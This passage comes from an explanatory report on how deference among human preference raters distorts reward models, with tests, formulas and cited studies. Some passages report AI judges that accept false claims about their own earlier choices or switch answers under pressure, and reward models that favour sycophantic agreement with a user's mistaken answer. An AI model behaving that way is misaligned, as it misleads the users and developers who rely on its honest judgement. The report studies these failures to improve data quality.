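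The effective number can even rise as the labels get worse. Hossain and colleagues simulated comparisons on which a biased group of AI judges favoured the wrong response. When they raised the share of these comparisons to 20%, the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, although the majority was wrong on nearly all of these comparisons. Judges outside the group presumably disagreed with those inside it, which lowered the average correlation.

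### Seeing whose answers move

The easiest but weakest test is to compare first-round labels with final ones. Suppose a junior and a senior rater disagree on 200 comparisons, then see each other's answers. The junior switches on 90 and the senior on 30. This shows that the senior has more influence, but the junior may be switching because the senior is right.

Known answers help to distinguish deference from the correction of mistakes. Suppose the senior was right on 120 of the 200 comparisons and wrong on 80. A junior who switches on 54 of the 120 and 36 of the 80 gives way 45% of the time whether the senior is right or wrong. A junior who switches on 82 of the 120 and 8 of the 80 has the same total of 90 switches, but most of those switches correct real mistakes.

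This test can't detect deference that affects the first label, because a rater who has already given the answer they think the reviewer wants has no reason to change it later.

### Checking whether errors coincide

Errors on comparisons with known answers can reveal this earlier deference. Suppose two raters judge 200 such comparisons and each gets 60 wrong. If their errors are independent and the comparisons are equally hard, they should both be wrong on about 18. If they are both wrong on 39, ρ is (0.195 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.5.

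Cases where every rater is wrong are a particularly sensitive sign that labels are not independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All 14 are wrong on about one item in 20 million if they are independent, but one in 2,000 with a modest underlying correlation of 0.2.

The company then has to allow for the difficulty of the questions. Kohli did this for nine AI judges by sorting 1,000 questions into three bands by how much people had disagreed about them. Within each band, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among the questions 10,000 times. This kept each judge's error rate in each band but broke any other link between the judges. The average correlation was 0.39 in the real data and 0.06 after shuffling, and no shuffle came close to 0.39.

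With only three bands, items in the same band still vary in difficulty, which can make errors coincide. A company doing this with human raters should also measure difficulty using people outside the panel. If it uses the panel's own disagreements, deference will make hard comparisons look easy.

The answer key doesn't have to be perfect. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the reference answers at random, the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. Systematic mistakes are a bigger problem, because if the senior rater wrote the key, a junior who copies the senior's mistakes will appear to be right.

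Even a strong result doesn't show whether deference or a misleading guideline is the cause.

### Giving the same items to two panels

A company can help separate these causes by using two panels of raters that never communicate. It assigns raters to the panels at random, gives both panels the same comparisons and guidelines, and measures agreement within and between them. Random assignment matters because a panel of nurses and a panel of programmers may honestly disagree.

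If four raters in each of two panels copy their own panel's senior rater half the time, agreement within panels averages 73%. Raters from different panels agree only 58% of the time, because the two seniors make unrelated mistakes. If nobody copies but a guideline determines everyone's answers on 35% of comparisons, agreement is 73% both within and between panels. Higher agreement within panels than between them therefore points to a cause inside the panels, though that could be a shared conversation rather than deference to one person. Hofer and colleagues found such a gap after discussions between hospital reviewers.

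Comparing the panels' average answers gives another check. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) measures the reliability of one rater by correlating scores from two separate draws of raters, then uses the Spearman–Brown formula to predict the reliability of a larger panel. If single raters' scores have a correlation of *r*, the predicted correlation between the averages of two panels of *k* raters is *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]. For crowdworkers scoring the coherence of texts, *r* was 0.49 and the predicted correlation for panels of five was 0.83.

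The prediction assumes that raters within a panel err independently, so a correlation lower than predicted is a warning that they may not. In the example with two seniors, single raters from different panels have a correlation of 0.16 if A and B are each correct half the time. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.49 between the averages of five raters, but because of the copying the actual correlation would be only 0.28.

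Comparing two panels can't reveal a mistake in the guidelines that both follow. Krippendorff's rules suggest a further comparison, with a new panel that receives only the written instructions. If its labels differ from those of the experienced panels, the experienced raters may be relying on habits they picked up in training or from one another.

### Randomising what raters see

To find out whether showing names, ranks or answers changes the labels, the company has to randomize which of these raters see and keep everything else the same. For example, it could measure how often a dispute ends with the senior rater's first answer. The test might be designed to detect a rise from 40% when ranks are hidden to 50% when they are visible.

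The outcome of one dispute has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 with ranks hidden and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with ranks visible. With *n* disputes in each arm, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of √(0.49/*n*). To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of reaching that, the true difference must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors. This gives

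*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 385 per arm

Halving the shift to five percentage points raises the requirement to about 1,530 disputes. Only comparisons on which the two raters disagree count as disputes, so if they disagree on 42% of comparisons, the company needs about 920 comparisons in each arm to obtain 385 disputes.

The company needs even more disputes if the same people settle many of them, since a persuasive senior will win repeatedly. Suppose it assigns whole pairs of raters to one arm or the other, each pair settles 20 disputes, and the outcomes within a pair have a correlation of 0.05. The number of disputes required then grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 750 disputes, or 38 pairs, per arm.

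The test would need fewer disputes if each pair worked in both arms, because a persuasive senior would affect both equally. This design suits a test of showing raters other people's answers, which the tool can turn on for some comparisons and off for others. It works less well for names and ranks, because raters who learn them on one comparison may recognise their colleagues on the next. UAI's organisers avoided that problem by assigning each reviewer to only one condition.

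The analyst must also avoid counting every vote as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues tested whether ten AI judges significantly preferred one set of responses to another. In up to 28% of their samples, the difference was significant when they counted each vote separately but not when they counted each comparison once. In one case, the same 1,000 votes gave a difference of 2.03 standard errors by the first method and 1.52 by the second.

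### Deference, guidelines or learning

The table shows what to expect on factual items if raters are deferring to a senior, following a shared guideline or learning from a good reason.

| Test | Deference to a senior | Shared guideline | Learning from a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senior is wrong | Juniors often follow anyway | Juniors may make the same error before seeing the senior's answer | Juniors usually keep their own answer |
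| Hide the senior's rank but show the reason | Fewer juniors switch | Little change | About as many juniors switch |
| Correct the guideline for a new panel | Little change | The shared error becomes rarer | Little change |
| Give the rater a similar item alone | The old mistake often returns | The old mistake returns | The rater often avoids the mistake |

A rater who changes a label after a pharmacist points out that a response confused pounds with kilograms should catch the same confusion when working alone on a later prompt. If the rater misses it, the pharmacist's title may have mattered more than the explanation.

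This last test works poorly on questions of taste. A rater who has learned that the reviewer likes short answers will choose short answers when alone too, and the labels will look like a stable personal preference. Randomly assigning raters to reviewers with different known tastes would help. If raters' first-round labels drift towards their reviewer's taste over several weeks, the raters are probably learning what the reviewer wants.

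A junior rater may switch to a senior rater's label partly because the senior gave a good reason and partly because of the senior's job title, so the useful result is how much the switching rate changes when the title is hidden.

### Records to keep

Asking raters whether anyone influenced them can't replace recording what they did, because their accounts may be inaccurate. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, gave six of Google's in-house raters a tool for highlighting words. All six said it was useful, but the logs showed that one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspected that raters might feel they had to praise the tool to keep their jobs, though some may not have been used to it yet.

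Their software also logged how long each decision took and how often raters changed their top choice before submitting it. The number of changes was significantly related to how well raters agreed, so recording these changes as well as the final answer can help identify difficult comparisons.

For the tests above, a company needs to keep:

- **Times.** When the rater opened the comparison, first chose an answer and submitted it. A rater who submitted before the senior did can't have copied the senior's label from the screen.
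- **What was on screen.** Any names, ranks, votes, reasons or AI suggestions, along with the order of the two responses and the version of the guidelines. Without this, nobody can later separate labels that raters gave alone from the rest.
- **Edits.** Every earlier answer, including the first-round label, and the time of each change.
- **Reviewer actions.** Who returned, overruled or scored a label, when they did so, and what they told the rater. If a rater resubmits a label after a reviewer returns it, the new label is not a first-round label.
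- **Assignments.** A code for each rater, the panel they belonged to, who trained and reviewed them, and the experimental arm.

These logs don't record what raters tell each other in a chat channel or by phone. If the tool shows no contact between two raters but their errors coincide far more often than item difficulty can explain, the company should ask whether they talk elsewhere and whether the same person trained them.

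Detailed logs can also create the pressure they are meant to reveal, because a rater who knows that a supervisor can see every hesitation and disagreement has another reason to choose a safe label. Supervisors should therefore have no access to the logs, and the analyst needs only the raters' codes, not their names.

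## Training a reward model on labels that may be dependent

Even a company with good logs may not know which raters copied their answers, but it still has to train a reward model on the labels it has. The harm to the model depends on whether raters made random mistakes, copied one another or all followed the same person.

### From labels to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response a number called its reward, *r*. The probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

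P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 0.41 gives 60%, 1.39 gives 80% and 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the differences, and so the probabilities, unchanged.

During training, a neural network reads the prompt and both responses and produces the two rewards. An algorithm then adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss:

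loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

The loss is 0.22 if the network gave the chosen response a probability of 80%, and 1.61 if the probability was only 20%.

Suppose a share *q* of the labels on a comparison favours A. The average loss is then −*q* log P − (1 − *q*) log(1 − P), which is smallest when P equals *q*. So the reward difference that fits the labels best is the log-odds of *q*:

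r_A − r_B = log[*q* / (1 − *q*)]

A real network only approximates this, because it has to fit thousands of comparisons at once.

Developers usually treat each label as one person's answer drawn at random from the whole population. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes this assumption as widespread but often unconscious. If it holds, *q* approaches the share of people who prefer A as labels accumulate, even if each rater contributes only a few. The assumption fails if many labels repeat one person's answer.

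### Noise, copying and deference

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A when they judge alone, so that the correct reward difference is 0.41.

Random errors shrink this difference. If tired raters enter the wrong answer 20% of the time, the share of labels for A falls to 56% and the difference to 0.24. Response A still gets most of the labels, so with enough of them the company will rank the two responses correctly.

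When raters copy each other, a few opinions look like many. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within each group. Their labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. If 60% of 1,000 independent raters chose A, the share in the population would probably be between 57% and 63%. With 48 raters, the likely range would be 46% to 74%, so the company couldn't be sure that most people prefer A. The Bradley–Terry loss treats all 1,000 labels as independent.

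If raters copy whoever happens to be nearby, the expected share for A stays at 60%. Deference to one person changes the share itself. Suppose a share *d* of the labels copies a senior rater who prefers A with probability *s*. The other labels come from raters who judge alone and prefer A with probability *p*. The share of labels for A is then

*q* = (1 − *d*)*p* + *ds*

and the reward model learns

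r_A − r_B = log{[(1 − *d*)*p* + *ds*] / [1 − (1 − *d*)*p* − *ds*]}

Suppose raters judging independently prefer A 60% of the time (*p* = 0.6), the senior always prefers A (*s* = 1), and half the labels copy the senior (*d* = 0.5). The share of labels favoring A is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, and the reward difference between A and B rises from 0.41 to 1.39, so one person's opinion turns a mild preference into a strong one. If the senior always prefers B, the share falls to 0.3 and the difference to −0.85, and the reward model ranks B first. The ranking reverses once more than one label in six copies the senior.

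The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, so if a company buys a million more labels in the same way, its estimate will be very precise but still wrong.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive the same formula for a different cause, stressful working conditions that change raters' judgement. They point out that correlation between raters doesn't change the average shift and only makes it harder to measure. Their paper presents a hypothesis with illustrative figures, and nobody seems to have measured *d* on a commercial rating project either.

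Training the language model can enlarge the shift. Developers usually penalise the model, with strength λ, for moving too far from its starting point. In the idealised case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe, a shift of Δ in the reward difference multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by e^(Δ/λ). The senior's influence above shifted the difference by 0.98, which multiplies the odds by 2.7 if λ is 1 and by 7.1 if λ is 0.5.

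Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a similar bias, raters' tendency to favour responses that agree with the user. They show that a reward model can retain this bias even when it is trained on unlimited labels. They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. On 30–40% of these, responses that agreed with the user received a higher average reward than responses that corrected the mistake. When the researchers generated more responses and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement with the user rose on those questions and fell on the others. This bias favours users rather than senior colleagues, but a reward model would learn any other consistent bias in the same way.

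### When each comparison has one label

Dependent labels can distort a reward model even when each comparison has only one label, because the model learns from features that many responses share, such as length. Suppose a company buys one label on each of 10,000 comparisons between a shorter and a longer response of otherwise equal quality. Raters who judge alone prefer the shorter one 60% of the time, but half the labels follow a reviewer who always prefers it. The shorter response then wins 80% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it 1.39 higher than the longer one instead of 0.41 higher. With only one label per comparison, the company can't see whether raters would have disagreed.

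The raters needn't have seen anyone else's label. They can learn the reviewer's taste from returned work and scores.

The contractor can produce the same shift by choosing who stays. Suppose 60 of 100 raters always prefer the shorter response and 40 always prefer the longer one. The reviewer gives the second group lower scores, and half of them are removed from the project. Of the remaining 80 raters, 75% prefer shorter responses, so the reward difference rises to 1.10. All 80 judged honestly and alone, so this shift doesn't require deference.

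Lambert observes in *Preference Data* that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models, which raises questions about how their workplace affects the labels. A company could begin to answer these questions by checking whether the raters it dropped and the raters it kept had labeled the same comparisons differently before receiving any feedback.

The kind of response that most labels favour doesn't always get a higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues show that a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. If 60% of labels favour the shorter response on each of nine comparisons but 99% favour the longer one on a tenth, the average log-odds for the shorter response is slightly negative, at −0.09. Counting how often the reviewer's favourite kind of response wins therefore gives only a rough idea of what the reward model has learned.

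### Raters who defended the wrong response

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold their choices, and then how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and gave each of them 20 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. After ten of these choices, participants had to explain their decision on a page that showed only one response. On four of those ten pages, Wu secretly showed the response they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

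Participants objected to only 18 of 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unreported. This is close to the 87% rate of choice blindness in the original experiment, which used photographs of faces. Of the 50 participants, 39 objected to none of their four swaps.

The explanations give a more mixed picture:

| What the explanation was based on | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant said the response was not the one they chose | 18 | 9% |
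| The response the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

In about a third of the cases, participants gave reasons that fitted their real choice. They may have had a preference but skimmed the page, or noticed the mistake and not bothered to object. Only 21% clearly defended the response they had rejected. AI models did most of the sorting, with manual checks, so the boundaries between the categories are approximate.

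Wu's study is useful mainly as a warning about audits. If people can write a sensible defence of a response they rejected, such a defence is weak evidence that a label reflects the rater's own judgement. The 91% isn't an error rate for preference labels, because Wu swapped the responses after participants had clicked, and a real project would have recorded the click. The study doesn't measure deference either, because participants didn't see anyone else's opinion.

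AI judges can also accept false claims about their own choices. Wu had fifteen language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, choose between two responses and then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some models relied on their written reasoning to detect it. When Wu removed that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

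In another condition, Wu told the model the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of switching to the other response was 91%. A company that replaces its raters with AI judges still has to keep other people's opinions out of the prompt.

### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

For the second test, Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), on the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels at random. Wu then tested both on 8,552 other comparisons with their original labels.

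The average gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses halved when Wu reversed 16.3% of the labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, meaning how often the model gave the chosen response the higher reward, barely changed. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%. It fell to chance only at 50%, when the labels contained no information.

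The Bradley–Terry formula explains why reversals affect the reward gap and accuracy differently. Random reversals pull every reward difference towards zero, but they don't change which response scores higher if fewer than 50% of labels are reversed, and accuracy depends only on which one does. The formula also predicts that the gap should halve at about 25% reversals for slight preferences and 19% when nine raters in ten agree. Gemma's 32.6% is higher than the formula allows, perhaps because the network didn't fit the labels exactly. Larger models may tolerate even more reversals, and commercial reward models are usually much larger than either of these.

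Reversing the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed what both models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. If raters are easier to sway when they have only a slight preference, deference will be most common on the comparisons where wrong labels did the most harm.

Wu also checked whether a damaged reward model picks worse responses. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 candidates, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Wu then scored the selections with the reward model trained on the original labels. A reward model trained with half its labels reversed did no better than random selection, yet the reward it gave its own selections kept rising as the number of candidates grew. An engineer watching only that reward would have thought selection was working. However, Wu judged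 quality with a reward model rather than with people, and did not test the final step of training a language model on the rewards.

### Why deference can look like better data

Labels that follow a senior rater all shift the learned reward in the same direction, unlike the reversed labels in Wu's main test, which had no consistent direction. The table gives the learned reward difference when 60% of raters who judge alone prefer A.

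| Share of labels affected | Reversed at random | Copy a senior who prefers A | Copy a senior who prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.75 | −0.08 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.94 | −0.32 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.39 | −0.85 |

Random errors shrink the reward gap, so a manager who watches it would notice them. When raters defer to someone who shares the majority's view, the gap grows, which looks like an improvement. The model's accuracy on further labels from the same raters also rises. A model that ranks A first agrees with 60% of the labels if everyone judges alone, and with 80% if half the raters copy the senior rater, who prefers A.

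So a company can't use Wu's thresholds to decide how much deference is safe. A better test would use a dataset with a code for each rater. Researchers could train a small model to predict one rater's choices, replace 10%, 20% or 30% of everyone else's labels with those predictions, and see how the reward model changes. Nobody seems to have run this test.

Some methods for cleaning data could make the effects of deference worse. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on public human labels, then reversed the labels that conflicted with the model's predictions, which came to 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of another dataset. Language models trained on the changed data did better, so many of the labels it reversed were probably mistakes. But suppose half the raters follow a senior who prefers A, and 20% of the labels favour B. Those labels all come from people who judged alone, and reversing them would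 remove every independent judgment that differed from the senior's.

### Keeping first-round labels and vote shares

Training on first-round labels removes the changes raters made after seeing other answers. This assumes they weren't already guessing what the reviewer wanted. If it cuts the share of copied labels from 50% to 20%, the reward difference in the example falls from 1.39 to 0.75, still well above 0.41. It can't recover the judgments of raters the contractor has already dropped.

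When a comparison has several labels, the company can also train on the share of votes for each response instead of the majority's choice. Majority voting exaggerates preferences even if nobody defers. If 60% of people prefer A, the majority of five independent raters will choose A 68% of the time, and a reward model trained on majority labels learns a reward difference of 0.77 instead of the 0.41 it would learn from vote shares.

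*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compared several ways of handling disagreement when training a model to be less toxic. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority voting and 0.039 for requiring full consensus. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites a survey in which training on vote shares generally made models' confidence more accurate.

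An ordinary reward model may still fail to learn which comparisons people disagree on. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined MultiPref and the full set of individual ratings from HelpSteer2. On 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one expressed more than a slight preference. The researchers traced most of the disagreement to vague prompts or to taste, such as preferences about length and format.

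They then trained Bradley–Terry reward models, which give each response a single number, on majority labels and on every rater's label. Neither version reliably distinguished comparisons that divided raters from ones on which they agreed, scoring between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models that predicted a spread of rewards for each response scored between 0.55 and 0.65. The best of these was about as accurate as the Bradley–Terry models at predicting which response raters preferred.

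If five raters follow their team leader, the vote is 5–0 whatever each of them thinks, and a reward model trained to predict the spread of votes will learn to predict agreement. A company that wants to preserve disagreement should therefore calculate vote shares from first-round labels.

### Counting a group as one source

If eight raters discussed a comparison and all chose A, while two raters elsewhere chose B, the vote is 8–2 and the reward difference is 1.39. If the company counts the eight as one source, the vote becomes 1–2 and the difference is −0.69.

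Counting the eight raters as one is right if seven of them merely repeated what the eighth thought. If they partly judged for themselves, it discards useful evidence. A fairer weight is the effective number of raters. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the eight would count as 1.8 raters, and the vote would be nearly even, at 1.8 to 2.

The company has to know who talked to whom, which its logs may not show. With one label per comparison, it could instead give each reviewer's team the same total weight, so that a large team's labels don't skew the whole dataset toward its reviewer's taste. This helps only if the reviewers have different tastes, which they won't if they all learned the same one from the client.

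Weighting also can't recover the labels the eight raters would have given alone. It limits one leader's influence on the reward model, but the team's label is still the leader's opinion.

### Modelling each rater

A company that knows who gave each label can try to estimate how reliable each rater is. The best-known method comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. It needs no answer key and alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out:

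1. Estimate the probability of each possible true answer from the raters' labels, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
2. Compare each rater's labels with those estimates to update the rater's error rates.

The algorithm can start from the majority vote, and it repeats its steps until the estimates stop changing. When raters err independently, it can be more accurate than a simple majority vote because it gives more weight to raters it estimates to be more reliable.

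The method fails when raters share errors. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time, but two of them always copy a third. These three win every majority vote, so the algorithm starts by treating their answer as the truth on every comparison. It then estimates that the three are right 100% of the time and that the two independent raters are right only 58% of the time. The next pass gives the three even more weight. The final labels are only 70% accurate, but the algorithm assigns them a probability of 100%. Counting the three as one source would leave three independent opinions, whose majority is right 78% of the time.

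Knowing each rater's true accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct an example with three AI judges, each voting 0 or 1. The first and third usually vote alike, and the second usually differs from them. When the first votes 0 and the others vote 1, a method that uses each judge's correct error rates but assumes independence gives a 96.8% probability that the answer is 1. The real probability is 3.8%, because this combination of votes is far rarer when the answer is 1 than when it is 0. The researchers chose the numbers to make the point, so errors this large may be unusual. They also prove that a method that assumes independence can keep getting a fixed share of items wrong however many judges are added, even if each judge is better than chance.

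Their alternative adds a term for each pair of judges, measuring how often the two vote alike beyond what the true answer explains. With six AI judges, it was more accurate than weighted majority voting on all three tasks:

| Task | Weighted majority, assuming independence | Model with terms for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 82% | 90% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 72% | 79% |
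| Whether a summary is correct | 61% | 68% |

This would be harder with people. Six judges form 15 pairs, but 50 raters form 1,225, and most pairs will have judged few of the same comparisons. If each comparison gets only one label, no two raters will have judged the same one.

Other models of raters have related weaknesses. GLAD, an extension of the Dawid–Skene approach, also estimates how hard each item is, which accounts for raters making the same error because an item is difficult, but not because they copied each other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes a model that gives each rater a single number for how closely their choices follow the difference in rewards. If most labels follow a senior, a rater who always copies that senior will appear highly consistent.

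*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes estimating raters' reliability during alignment training. The method works best with a code for each rater, which MultiPref has and HelpSteer2 lacks. It could also wrongly classify an independent rater as unreliable if most of the other raters copy the same person.

A simpler correction is possible if the company has test items with known answers. Suppose raters choose A on 80% of test items where A is right and on 30% where B is right. If they choose A on 65% of a new batch, A is right on (0.65 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 70% of it. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that this kind of correction, unlike Dawid–Skene, doesn't require raters to be independent, because it uses only their average error rates. But those rates have to be the same in the new batch. If raters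 defer more on medical questions than on travel questions, each subject needs its own test items. Without known answers, the company has to estimate the error rates from the labels themselves. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that this can be brittle in reward modelling.

Questions of taste have no known answers, but the company can model the reviewers' influence. It would randomly assign raters to reviewers with different known tastes, then fit a reward model with an extra term for how much each reviewer's team favours, say, shorter responses. The company would leave that term out when scoring new responses. With only one reviewer, the model can't separate the reviewer's taste from the raters' own.

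Training several reward models on the same labels and averaging their scores is no substitute for independent labels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains, for AI judges, that averaging leaves shared errors in place. If the labels favour a senior rater's taste, every model trained on them will too.

### Testing on raters from outside

Developers usually set aside some comparisons to test a reward model. If they pick these at random, the same raters label both the training set and the test set, and predicting a senior rater's taste raises the model's test score. Developers should instead set aside a group of raters who have had no contact with the training group, its reviewers or its chat channels.

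In the example where 60% of raters who judge alone prefer A and half the labels copy a senior rater's, the reward model's accuracy depends on who supplies the test labels.

| The senior prefers | The model ranks first | Agreement with the same team's labels | Agreement with outside raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 80% | 60% |
| B | B | 70% | 40% |

A large gap between the last two columns can be a sign of deference, but does not prove it, because outside raters may have different tastes or training. Randomly assigning raters to the two groups before the project starts would rule out most of those differences.

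Accuracy alone can miss the problem because the mistake is in the size of the reward difference. When the senior prefers A, the model ranks the responses in the same order as one trained on independent labels, so both agree with 60% of outside raters. To detect the mistake, the company can take all the comparisons where the model gives one response about an 80% probability of being preferred and check whether about 80% of outside raters choose it. If only 60% do, the model is overconfident. With 400 outside labels on different comparisons, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so a 20-point gap would be easy to see.

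Zhang, Milli and colleagues had many people judge the same prompts for the Community Alignment dataset, so researchers could run a version of this test on it by training the reward model on some raters' labels and testing it on others'. But any mistake caused by the shared instructions would appear in both groups' labels.

Outside raters are also the wrong standard when the training raters stand in for the designers, a role Coyne calls extension. If the designers want short answers and the public prefers long ones, the reward model should score short answers higher, even though outside raters would not. The designers should label the test set themselves, each working alone, before they see the reward model's scores.
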